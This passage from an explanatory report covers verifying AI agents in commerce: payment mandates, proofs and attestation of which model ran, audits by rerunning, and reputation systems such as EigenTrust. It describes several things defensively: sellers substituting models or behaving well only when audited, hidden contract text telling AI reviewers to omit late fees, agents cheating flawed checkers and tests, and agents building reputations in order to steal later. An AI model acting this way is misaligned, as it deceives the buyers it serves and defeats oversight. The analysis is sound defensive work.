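|---|---|---|
| Supplier's card-signing key | Sign a card that sends buyers to the thief's address | Buyers stop accepting the key |
| Buyer's agent's key | Place orders under any open mandates the thief also obtains | The mandates' limits and expiry dates |
| Manager's key | Sign new mandates | Revocation of her credential and any limit on her card |
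| Agent company's key | Sign mandates in the name of any of its users | Verifiers stop accepting the key, which also blocks honest users |

In AP2's second model, the agent company's key is the most dangerous of these because verifiers accept signatures made with it in place of many users' own signatures. AP2 requires the company to prevent the agent from accessing this key.

A careless issuer can cause similar harm without any theft. If a bank gives a credential in the manager's name to an impostor, the impostor's mandates will pass every later check. The supplier can't detect the mistake because it relies on the bank to verify the manager's identity. Its only defense is to stop accepting that bank's credentials, which would also turn away the bank's honest customers.

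Ordinary messages between agents have less protection than the card or the mandates. An encrypted connection protects a message while it travels between two computers, but it adds nothing to the message that can be checked later. Companies often hold incoming messages in a queue until an agent is free. If the supplier's message has no signature of its own, an agent that takes it from the queue an hour later can't tell whether another program changed it or put it there.

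In long A2A tasks, the supplier's server can send updates to an address that the buyer has registered. Ghumare recommends a separate secret for each registration, which lets the buyer's server reject updates from strangers. Once the server accepts an update and puts it in a queue, the secret no longer protects the content. The supplier may also deliver the same update more than once, so the buyer's software must not place a second order when it reads a duplicate.

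Some vendors add signatures to individual messages. According to the guide *A2A Protocol*, a product called Oktsec signs the sender, recipient, content and time together. Signing the recipient lets an agent detect a message that was meant for another agent, and signing the time helps it reject an old message that somebody has resent.

### What the system costs

Even the single coffee order uses several private keys. The supplier needs keys to sign its card, the order terms and its receipt. The manager, her agent, her bank and the payment processor each need one too. The owners have to store their keys safely, replace them regularly and tell others when one is lost. A large company can assign staff to this work, but a small coffee grower may have to pay a technology provider, which then becomes another party to trust.

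Verifiers also save work by accepting only a few large issuers, but this gives those issuers the power to exclude people. If the only bank that suppliers recognise revokes the manager's credential by mistake, her agent can't buy from any of them. Accepting more issuers reduces this power but increases the chance that one is careless.

Mandates also reveal a buyer's intentions. A supplier that knew the chain would pay $2,500 would have little reason to offer $2,400. AP2 reduces this problem by sending the supplier the checkout mandate, which lists the goods, and sending the payment companies the payment mandate, which contains the price limit. An agent can also hide the parts of a mandate that don't concern the current order, such as the names of other suppliers it was allowed to use.

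However, AP2 lets one company play several roles. A supplier that runs its own payment processing would also receive the payment mandate. It would already have signed the terms of this order by then, but it could use its knowledge of the $2,500 limit in the next negotiation.

### Adoption and standards in 2026

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports that the number of organisations supporting A2A rose from just over 50 in April 2025 to more than 150 a year later, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and SAP. The foundation hosts the project, and its count doesn't show how many companies let their agents trade with outsiders or how many sign their cards.

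Companies are also moving to version 1.0 at different speeds. Ghumare notes that the JavaScript software kit reached a full 1.0 release on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now oversees A2A, an agent must treat any request without a version number as version 0.3. Cards could include signatures in version 0.3, but version 1.0 was the first to specify exactly how to produce and check them.

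AP2 is at an earlier stage. Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to *What is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)?*. But on 28 July 2026 Lumar, which makes software for checking websites, rated its adoption as "early pilots" and found no verified production use by a third party. So there is little evidence of how well mandates work in real use, when users set the limits and attackers try to get around them.

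In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. Two of the alliance's working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments, are continuing the work. Some of the underlying technology is already standard, including the published internet specification AP2 uses for credentials that can hide some of their contents. But the method that connects a user's signed mandate to the one her agent signs comes from a 2026 draft by a single author, so the format of delegation chains could still change.

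## Proving which model ran and what it computed

AP2's mandates can prove that a company authorised a payment, but not that the company received what it paid for. Suppose the café chain's purchasing agent pays another company's agent to have a large language model review a 3,000-word supply contract. The seller could save money by using a small model, and the review could look much the same, so the purchasing agent needs evidence that the seller ran the model it charged for.

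*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a seller could save money: running a smaller or older model, storing the model's numbers less precisely, skipping some of its layers, dropping part of the contract, or returning a saved answer to a similar request. A signed receipt would not help, because the seller itself would sign it.

The buyer can check the text for signs that a different model wrote it. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) sends a provider 200 requests, for less than $0.16, and measures how typical the answers are of the advertised model. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers up to 6.9% of the time. This can expose a dishonest seller over many requests, but it can't show which model wrote one particular contract review. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*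 (2025) warns that a provider may recognise test questions and use the real model only for them.

### How a seller proves a model's answer

A zero-knowledge proof can cover a single answer. The seller first commits to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Its software hashes each small piece of the weights, then hashes the results together in pairs until one short code remains. The seller publishes this code, which would no longer match if the weights were changed. The buyer still has to know that the code belongs to the advertised model. If the weights are public, anyone can compute the code and compare. If they are secret, the buyer needs a trusted party to vouch for the code, as Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

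Next, the software turns the model's computation into equations. This is easy for multiplication and addition, which make up most of a language model's work, but not for other steps, such as exponentials. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that for such a step, the software puts every allowed pair of input and output in a table and proves that each pair it used appears there.

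A large model produces far too many equations for the buyer to check one by one. A technique called sumcheck lets the buyer check a long sum at a few random points instead. Suppose one step multiplies 2 by 4 and 3 by 5 and adds the results, which gives 23. The numbers 2 and 3 are the values of 2 + x at x = 0 and x = 1, and the numbers 4 and 5 are the values of 4 + x. The seller multiplies the two expressions and sends

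g(x) = (2 + x)(4 + x) = x² + 6x + 8.

The buyer's software checks that g(0) + g(1) = 23. It then picks a random x, say 10, and checks that g(10), which is 168, equals 12 × 14. A seller that claimed a total of 24 would have to send a different formula, and two different formulas of this kind can agree at two values of x at most. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system in which x has about 2¹²⁴ possible values, so a false formula has almost no chance of passing.

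For longer sums, each round halves the number of terms, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. The buyer doesn't need to be online, because the seller's software derives each random number from a hash of everything already in the proof. Anyone can check the proof later. The software can also add random masks so that the values in the proof reveal nothing about the weights, which makes the proof zero-knowledge.

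### What the proofs cost

zkLLM (2024) was the first system to prove the computation of language models of a useful size. It took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. But a model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer one pass at a time would take about 18 days.

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a faster method for small models. It proved a computation by GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in 21.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. Newer systems can prove a whole sequence at once, and two that appeared in November 2026 handle much larger models: FlashProve, from Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and Sable, from Solberg at MoonMath.ai.

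| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 s | Under 200 kB | 2.4 s (for the 7-billion version) |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 17–21 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
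| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | 398 s | 345.7 MiB | 40 s |

Each system ran on one graphics processor (GPU), but the GPUs were of different types. FlashProve's model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, which is why the prover can handle it. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. The company has not published its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

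Proving a computation still takes much more computing time than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens of Qwen2.5 as its own software takes to compute them. FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as a standard system, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The extra expense can still be small. Solberg puts a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents of GPU time, and at the same GPU price the computation itself costs about 0.13 cents. The contract review, at roughly 4,000 tokens, would just about fit in a proof of that size, but it is too long for FlashProve, which handles at most 1,024 tokens.

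FlashProve hides the model's weights but, according to Infobae, not its architecture. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal all the weights. A seller who used Sable for long therefore couldn't keep the weights secret.

The two systems also cover different parts of an answer. By default, FlashProve checks one token, and an optional setting checks every token against a looser rule. Solberg points out that FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short, so a contract review that stopped just before its warning about late fees could pass. Sable proves every token and the rule for when the model stops.

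Sable and FlashProve both prove answers from a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, so the seller has to run that version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its versions of two other models scored less than two percentage points below the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. FlashProve's developers took 192 replies from a conventional version of their model, and Ticong reports that none of the replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. An honest seller that used conventional software would therefore usually fail an exact check.

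Song, an independent researcher, has designed a system that lets the seller keep its conventional software and proves only a random sample of the computation. If half of the computation is bad, each sample has a 50% chance of missing it, and 105 samples all miss with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The system needs that many samples because the seller could make up to 2⁶⁴ attempts in private and send only the one that passes. Even then, the chance that any attempt passes is below 2⁻⁴⁰. By default, this guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation is bad, so it doesn't cover a seller that skips slightly less. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. The prototype took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet proved that this version hides everything it should.

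### Attestation by the chip

Hardware attestation avoids most of this work by relying on the chip's maker. The seller runs the model in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory and prevents other software on the machine from reading or changing it. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded software, called the measurement, and signs it with a private key that the chip's maker vouches for. The buyer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the software it expects.

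The attestation shows which software started, but the buyer also has to confirm that this software produced the contract review. The enclave's software can create a key pair, include the public key in the attestation and sign each answer with the private key. It can also check the hash of the weights when it loads them, so a seller that swapped in a smaller model would get an error or a different measurement.

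Large models need enclaves that include the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the GPU works with an enclave on the main processor and that the two encrypt everything they exchange. NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, but its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

Confidential computing slows a model much less than generating a proof does. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured a performance loss of about 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-chosen settings and 30% to 40% with the usual ones. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that answers on the older H100 took about 21% longer with one model and 27% to 30% longer with another.

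In late 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors, including one called TEE.fail. The attacker connects a device between the processor and its memory and observes or manipulates the encrypted data that passes through. In some of the attacks, the researchers recovered keys that sign attestations. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these enclaves to withstand physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA likewise does not claim that the H100's protections withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

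That exclusion matters because the seller may own the machine. A seller with a stolen attestation key could sign a report saying the large model is running while actually running the small one. The buyer could insist on a machine in a big cloud company's data centre, where the seller can't open the case, but would then need separate evidence of where the machine is. Song adds that this kind of attestation ties the buyer to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

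### Running the task again

The buyer could also ask someone else to run the same model on the same contract and compare the results. However, two machines can both run the model correctly and get different results, because computers round as they add and the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

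GPUs split long sums in different ways depending on the type of chip, the software and how many requests they handle together. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that even a correct rerun may therefore not match the original exactly. A small difference usually has no visible effect, but it can change which token ranks highest when two are nearly tied, and every later token may then differ too.

One solution is to make all honest runs produce identical output, so that any mismatch is evidence of a fault. *EigenAI* (2026) does this by using the same hardware and software for every run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls whole-number arithmetic the simplest fix, because the order of addition then doesn't affect the result.

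The other solution is to allow a tolerance. The auditor feeds the seller's review into the model, rather than generating a new one, and compares the model's intermediate numbers with the seller's. *TAO* (2025) sets a limit for each type of operation by combining a mathematical bound on rounding errors with the errors measured on honest machines. If 99.9% of honest differences are below 0.002, for example, a limit of 0.002 will flag one honest comparison in 1,000. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but could let through a model whose weights the seller has stored less precisely. When the two sides disagree, TAO narrows the dispute to a single operation, which a referee can recompute with little computation.

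The buyer doesn't have to rerun every task. Let g be what the seller gains by cheating on one task, F the penalty if it is caught, and q the share of tasks that the buyer audits at random. Cheating doesn't pay on average when

q·F > g.

If a seller gains g = 1 from each task it cheats on and loses F = 50 each time it is caught, the buyer has to audit more than 2% of tasks to make cheating unprofitable. At a 3% audit rate, the seller gains 1 per cheated task but loses 1.5 on average. If it cheats on 100 tasks, it has a 95% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If audits detect only 80% of cheats, the buyer has to audit more than 2.5% of tasks.

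The buyer must audit real tasks and choose them after the seller has delivered its answers. Otherwise, the seller can behave well only when it expects a check. The buyer must also be able to collect the penalty. If the seller has deposited only 10 and can disappear, F is 10 and the buyer has to audit more than 10% of tasks. Somebody also has to judge whether the seller cheated. Hu and Rong describe a registry for checks, planned as part of the proposed standard ERC-8004. These checks include reruns by parties who risk their own deposits.

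Even frequent audits won't deter a seller who gains more from cheating once than it loses when caught. For example, a competitor might pay the seller 100 to hide a bad clause in one contract. Even if the buyer audited every task, the seller would lose only 50.

Reruns also require a second party that has the model, and if the model is secret, the seller may be the only one who has it. The buyer could instead combine audits with proofs by having the seller commit to every answer, then demanding proofs for a random 3% of them. If a proof takes 50 times as much compute as the task itself, this adds an average of 1.5 times the task's compute to each task.

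*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reduces the computation needed for each check. The seller commits to a record of the whole computation and reveals a few randomly chosen parts of it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. A single check is weaker evidence than a full proof, so the method suits a buyer that deals with the same seller many times or can impose a penalty.

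### The three methods compared

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Hardware attestation | Reruns at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | About 40 to 95 times the computation in the main tests | About 1–3% on new chips, up to 40% with poor settings | The audit rate times the cost of a rerun |
| Delay | Minutes | Almost none | None for the answer, but the buyer learns of a cheat later |
| What the buyer has to assume | The cryptography and the checking software are sound | The maker's keys are safe and nobody has tampered with the machine | The auditor is honest and the penalty is collectable |
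| Privacy | Can hide the weights from the buyer | Can hide both the contract and the weights from the machine's operator | The auditor sees the contract and needs the weights |

A proof that takes a minute and a half is fast enough for a contract that the café chain will sign next week, but too slow for an agent that has to answer a price offer within seconds. Attestation is the only one of the three methods that can also keep the contract secret from the company running the model, so even a buyer that trusts the seller might choose it for privacy.

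### A correct computation with a wrong answer

The identity of the model matters to the buyer mainly because it affects p, the probability that the answer is right. Suppose the large model is right about 95% of such contracts and the small one about 80%, and the trust threshold for signing is 0.9. With a valid proof, the buyer can use 0.95. Without one, p depends on how likely the buyer thinks a substitution is. If that chance is x, then

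p = 0.95 − 0.15x,

which stays above 0.9 as long as x is less than one-third. The proof therefore changes the decision only if the buyer strongly suspects the seller. And one review in 20 from the right model is still wrong, with a proof as valid as the other 19.

A proof can also be valid when the model's input was poisoned. If the contract contains hidden text telling AI reviewers to report no late fees, the large model may follow it, and the seller can still prove that this model wrote this answer to this text. The same applies if the seller's agent added a false web page to the input. Song explicitly does not cover whether material from outside tools is true. A proof that includes the full input lets an investigator see exactly what the model read, but the buyer cannot inspect any part the seller keeps secret.

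A seller could also run the right model 20 times and deliver the review it likes best, since models often choose their words partly at random. Each of the 20 reviews could have a valid proof. Sable can prevent this by computing the random choices from a number the buyer supplies, so the same input always produces the same review. In Song's system, the seller contributes a number of its own, and the guarantee does not cover a seller that tries many numbers.

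For some tasks, the buyer can check the result directly and doesn't need to know whether a cheap model or an expensive one produced it. If an agent writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step. If it plans the café chain's deliveries, a program can quickly confirm that every café gets its coffee and no van is overloaded, even if the plan was hard to find. Sound tests can do the same for code, to the extent that they cover what the code has to do.

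These checks are useful only if they test the right statement. A flaw in the checker let DeepMind's agents pass off trivial statements as proofs, and agents in another experiment cheated to pass a faulty test. FlashProve's developers proved the security of their protocol in Lean, a formal language of this kind. But according to Help Net Security, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, and a person still has to read the Lean statements to check that they express the right claims.

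Many tasks are only partly checkable. In the contract review, a program can confirm that each clause the reviewer quotes appears in the contract, but not that the reviewer found every clause that matters.

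## EigenTrust and the theory of reputation among agents

A buyer that can't check whether a contract review is complete can still ask past customers how the reviewer's work turned out. Some of them will be mistaken, and others may be the reviewer itself under another name, so a reputation system needs a way to weight each report.

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a reputation system for file-sharing networks, where anonymous users offered one another files and some of the files were fakes or carried viruses. Open networks of AI agents have a similar problem because strangers can join under any name and nobody can permanently keep a cheat out.

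### From ratings to scores

EigenTrust assumes that an agent that does good work probably also gives honest ratings, so it gives that agent's ratings more weight. This makes the scores circular, because each agent's score depends on its raters' scores, which depend on the scores of their own raters. The algorithm handles this by recalculating the scores repeatedly until they settle.

First, each agent counts its satisfactory dealings with every other agent and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It replaces negative results with zero and divides each count by the total, so that its ratings add up to 1. If sᵢⱼ is agent i's count for agent j, the normalised rating is

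cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0).

If the café chain's counts are 6 for one supplier, 2 for another and −3 for a third, its normalized ratings are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Without normalization, an agent could gain influence by reporting a million good deals with a friend. But normalization also loses information. A supplier that cheated the chain gets the same zero as one the chain has never dealt with, and two suppliers with equal ratings may both be excellent or mediocre.

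Next, the algorithm multiplies each rating by the rater's own score and adds up the weighted ratings each agent receives. These sums become the new scores, and the algorithm repeats the calculation with them. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

The last ingredient is a small set of pre-trusted agents, such as the network's founders. In every round, a fixed share of all trust, a, goes straight to them. The final scores satisfy

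t = (1 − a)·Cᵀt + a·p,

where t is the list of scores, C is the table of normalised ratings and p divides the reserved share among the pre-trusted agents. The small T means that the calculation adds up the ratings each agent receives, not the ones it gives. An agent that trusts nobody counts as trusting the pre-trusted agents.

A random walk gives the same scores. At each step, a visitor jumps to a pre-trusted agent with probability a, and otherwise moves to an agent chosen in proportion to the current agent's ratings. An agent's score is the share of time the visitor spends at that agent.

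Several other members of the network calculate each agent's score, so no central computer is needed. A majority vote settles any disagreement among them. A hash of the agent's ID determines which members calculate its score, so the agent can't choose them.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network in which up to 70% of users were hostile and always supplied fake files. Users chose whom to download from at random, with each source's chance of being chosen proportional to its score. Only about 10% of downloads were fake, and most of those came from honest users who had passed on a bad file by mistake. The test assumed that the network calculated the scores correctly, but a single group with more than 40% of the members could corrupt the majority votes.

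Always choosing the highest-scoring user was no better at avoiding fakes. It also overloaded a few popular users and gave newcomers no chance to earn a score. The researchers therefore reserved a 10% chance of choosing a user with a score of zero.

### What one false identity is worth

Take a network of three agents with a = 0.2, where only A is pre-trusted. A splits its trust equally between B and C, and both of them trust only A. B and C each receive 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of A's score, so

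t_A = 0.8 × (0.4 t_A + 0.4 t_A) + 0.2 = 0.64 t_A + 0.2,

which gives A a score of 0.556. C then creates a false identity, D, and gives it all its trust. D gives all its trust back to C.

| Agent | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.556 | 0.294 |
| B | 0.222 | 0.118 |
| C | 0.222 | 0.327 |
| D (false identity) | none | 0.261 |

C's score rises by 47%, although its work is no better and A's opinion of it has not changed. C gains because it has stopped passing trust back to A, which used to share that trust with B. In the random walk, a visitor at C used to have a 40% chance of being there again two steps later. Now the visitor goes back and forth between C and D, which raises the chance to 72%. A buyer that chooses among B, C and D in proportion to their scores will pick C or its false identity 83% of the time. Before the attack, it picked C half the time.

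The algorithm limits the damage. However many false identities C adds, C and its ring can hold no more than 0.588 between them, because that total depends on the trust that comes in from A. If A stopped trusting C, the whole ring would fall to zero. A group of identities gets no trust unless an honest agent has rated at least one of them, so an attacker has to do some good work first. Kamvar and colleagues considered a version of this strategy in which one group of users supplies genuine files and passes the trust it earns to a second group that supplies only fakes.

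Raising a reduces the gain from the attack. With a = 0.5, the same trick raises C's score by only 14%, from 0.167 to 0.190. But half of all trust then comes directly from the founders' list, so the scores reflect less of what other agents have learned. Attackers also have a reason to target the list, because if a pre-trusted agent joined C's ring, the ring would receive new trust in every round without earning it.

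### When names cost nothing

C's false identity is a small Sybil attack, in which one party runs many identities to gain undue influence. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network can't rule out such attacks under realistic conditions unless a central authority vouches for identities. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making it harder to join. Traupman mentions another option, making each new user pass a CAPTCHA, a test to distinguish humans from programs, but this can't help a network whose legitimate members are programs. Requiring a credential from a bank would make identities harder to get, but the network would then depend on the bank.

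A cheat can also escape its record if it can easily take a new name. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) draws on it for the point that reputation disciplines an agent less when its identity is easy to replace. If a supplier with a terrible record can return under a new name, the café chain has to treat every unknown supplier as a possible cheat, so an honest new supplier must accept small orders or low prices until it has a record.

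Some scoring rules resist Sybil identities better than others. Traupman cites a proof that every symmetric rule is vulnerable. A symmetric rule scores agents only by the pattern of ratings, so renaming the agents would not change the scores. An attacker can defeat it by copying the whole network with false identities that give one another the same ratings. Since the copy has the same pattern of ratings as the original, the attacker's best identity scores as well as the best honest agent.

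A rule can avoid this by being asymmetric, which means treating some agents differently from the start. According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021), Cheng and Friedman showed in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that certain asymmetric rules are immune. EigenTrust is asymmetric because it favours the pre-trusted agents, but C still profited in the example, so asymmetry alone is not enough.

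Suppose A instead scores each agent by multiplying the ratings along the strongest single chain from A to that agent. C gets 0.5 from A's direct rating. Any chain that reaches C through D has already passed through C, so D can't raise C's score. But D also gets 0.5, which gives the attacker two well-rated names to trade under. The rule also ignores most of the evidence, because it counts only the strongest chain even if a hundred other customers were satisfied.

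Stannat and colleagues propose stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's. Others accept that some manipulation will happen. In *MeritRank*, for example, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse aim for a system that tolerates Sybil identities.

### What a record says about an AI agent

A human trader's record is useful partly because the trader remains the same person, but an AI agent's name doesn't guarantee that the same software is behind it. Its owner can replace a large model with a small one overnight and keep the old ratings. Hardware attestation could tie a record to one version of the software, but then every new version would start without a record, even when the upgrade was legitimate.

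Software is also almost free to copy, so an owner can run a thousand copies of one agent under separate names and have some of them rate the others. Even when everyone is honest, fifty ratings or votes from agents that run on the same model give less information than fifty independent ones. When one copy of a seller's agent fails, that is evidence about all the other copies, but a buyer that sees only names can't tell which agents those are.

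An agent's record on easy tasks may be a poor predictor of its performance on hard ones. Suppose an agent has reviewed 980 simple contracts with 99% success and 20 complex ones with 60% success. Its overall success rate is about 98%, but a buyer with a complex contract should expect a rate nearer 60%. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation on purpose by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Storing the record on a blockchain, where nobody can alter it later, doesn't prevent this, because every entry is true.

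They suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each covering one kind of work. The café chain could then ask for agents with a credential for complex supply contracts. It would still need to know whether the issuer was competent, and few credentials would exist for new or rare kinds of work.

Tomašev and colleagues also separate reputation from trust. They define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that depends on the task and on who is delegating it. This fits the trust threshold L/(G + L). Two buyers can see the same record, estimate that the supplier is 95% likely to deliver, and rightly make different decisions. If a buyer would gain 10 from a delivery and lose 90 from a failure, its threshold is 90% and it can order. If the other buyer would lose 490 for the same gain, its threshold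 is 98% and it should not order.

A public score can't make this decision for every buyer, because it doesn't include what each buyer stands to lose or what the buyer knows privately. Kamvar and colleagues accounted for private knowledge by letting each user blend the network's scores with its own ratings, so that a user could avoid someone who had treated it badly but treated everyone else well.

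### When an agent cashes in its reputation

A good record attracts business, which gives an agent a reason to protect that record. But customers also entrust more money to an agent with a good record, which gives it more to steal. Gatta and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out which effect is stronger.

In the model, an agent's volume of business depends on how high its ratings are and how long a record supports them. In each period, the agent chooses between two actions. It can serve its customers honestly and earn a fee, or it can take a share of the money they have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation. The model becomes simple when reputations change very slowly. Let V be the agent's volume per period, f the fee rate, θ the share it could steal, R the cost of a new identity and N the value of its future business under the new name. The agent values income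 one period from now at β times its present worth. It stays honest when

f·V / (1 − β) ≥ θ·V − R + N.

The left side is the value of all present and future fees. In one of Gatta and colleagues' numerical tests, f is 6%, θ is 70% and β is 0.9, so each dollar of volume is worth 60 cents to an honest agent and 70 cents to a thief. The temptation to steal therefore grows with the agent's reputation, as it does whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − β).

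To put their settings in dollars, suppose the most successful agent handles $100,000 per period, a newcomer handles $1,000 and a new identity costs $5,000. The formula gives these results.

| Conditions | When the agent cheats |
|---|---|
| New identity costs $5,000 | Once it handles more than about $44,600 |
| New identity costs $8,000 | Once it handles more than about $74,600 |
| New identity is free | At any volume |
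| New identity costs $5,000 and the agent forfeits a 5% stake | Once it handles more than about $68,800 |
| New identity costs $5,000 and the agent forfeits a 10% stake | Never |
| New identity costs $5,000, no stake, β = 0.95 | Never |

An agent in the first row builds an excellent record by behaving honestly until it has enough business to make stealing from its customers worthwhile. Its early ratings are accurate, but customers can't tell from them that it will steal later.

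With β = 0.95, the agent gives more weight to future income, and each dollar of volume is worth $1.20 in fees. Reputation now keeps an established agent honest. But if new identities were also free, any agent handling less than $26,600 would cheat, restart and cheat again, so small and new agents would be the dangerous ones.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend strict limits for agents with little trust and minimal intervention for those with strong reputations. That works when reputation makes an agent more careful. If temptation grows with reputation, as it does with β = 0.9, this policy gives the least supervision to the agents with the strongest reason to cheat. A buyer could reduce this risk by limiting how much it entrusts to any one agent at a time, however good the agent's record. But the limit would have to apply to the combined total from all the agent's customers, since the agent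 can rob them all at once.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a design for stakes in which the seller places a deposit with neutral software before starting work. The task counts as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and posts a matching deposit. If the two sides can't settle the dispute automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses money. A buyer that finds a fault after the period has ended can still have the seller's reputation score lowered.

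In the table, the stake is a share of the agent's volume, and money tied up in it costs the agent 3% per period. This cost makes honest work less profitable. Gatta and colleagues find that when the cost is high enough, a larger stake can make an agent with a lot of business more tempted to cheat, although under their main assumptions this never makes an honest agent start cheating. They did not analyse stakes so large that the cost exceeds the agent's whole fee, but they think such stakes could backfire.

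Larger stakes also reduce honest agents' effort, because extra business brings in less profit. In the same model, a longer record increases effort, but a higher rating reduces it, since an agent that already has top ratings has little to gain from better work. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a stake should be just large enough to prevent cheating.

The agents in the table lose everything after a theft and start again. Cheating becomes more attractive if an agent can keep its name and part of its record, and in the numerical tests such an agent generally cheated at a wider range of reputations. A marketplace can therefore discourage cheating by erasing an agent's reputation after proven misconduct, provided that its judgements are reliable.

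No one has tested the model against data from a real market. It assumes that ratings reflect the quality of the work, so it leaves out false identities that praise one another. It also assumes that the agent calculates what is most profitable. This assumption may fit the owner, who can switch the agent's instructions at the right moment, better than a language model acting alone.

### Pooling what agents learn

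Most agents keep what they learn to themselves or share it within one organisation. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues argue in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) that this wastes useful knowledge, because many agents use the same tools, websites and services, and each has to discover separately which ones are unreliable. Earlier reputation systems for online services never got past the prototype stage because too few people submitted ratings. Agents could solve that problem, since they use services constantly and can write a review after each use with little effort.

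Their system, Cairn, lets an agent look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and submit a rating afterwards. Each rating runs from 0 to 1 and can include the reasons for it. The score starts from one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one. With g good ratings and b bad ones, all at full weight, the average is

m = (1 + g) / (2 + g + b).

Cairn then pulls this average towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. With n = g + b ratings, the confidence is c = n/(n + 3), and the score is c·m + (1 − c)·0.5. One very bad rating of a new supplier gives m = 1/3 and c = 1/4, so its score falls only from 0.5 to 0.458. Unlike EigenTrust, Cairn can distinguish a supplier that nobody has rated, which has a confidence of zero, from one with a bad record.

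Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so an agent can't rely on an old record. A supplier with 20 fresh good ratings scores about 0.90, but if nobody rates it for nine days, its score falls to about 0.63. This decay helps when an owner has changed the model behind the name. But bad records fade just as quickly. A supplier with 20 bad ratings scores 0.10, and after nine idle days its score recovers to 0.37, so a cheat can partly clear its record by waiting instead of taking a new identity.

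Chard and colleagues tested the scoring method in simulations with several kinds of dishonest agent. Some gave good answers at first and wrong ones later, and the system detected 95% of these agents within the simulated period. As their bad ratings faded, other agents began to use them again, and the system detected them again.

The way agents used the scores greatly affected how well the system identified agents that always gave wrong answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, detection was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents refused to deal with anyone below a fixed score and confidence, because they stopped using the suspects and so produced no new evidence about them. The 10% chance that EigenTrust gives to users with no score similarly helps to produce new evidence. For an expensive order, the café chain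 would still want a strict cut-off, and would have to rely on others to test doubtful suppliers with small orders.

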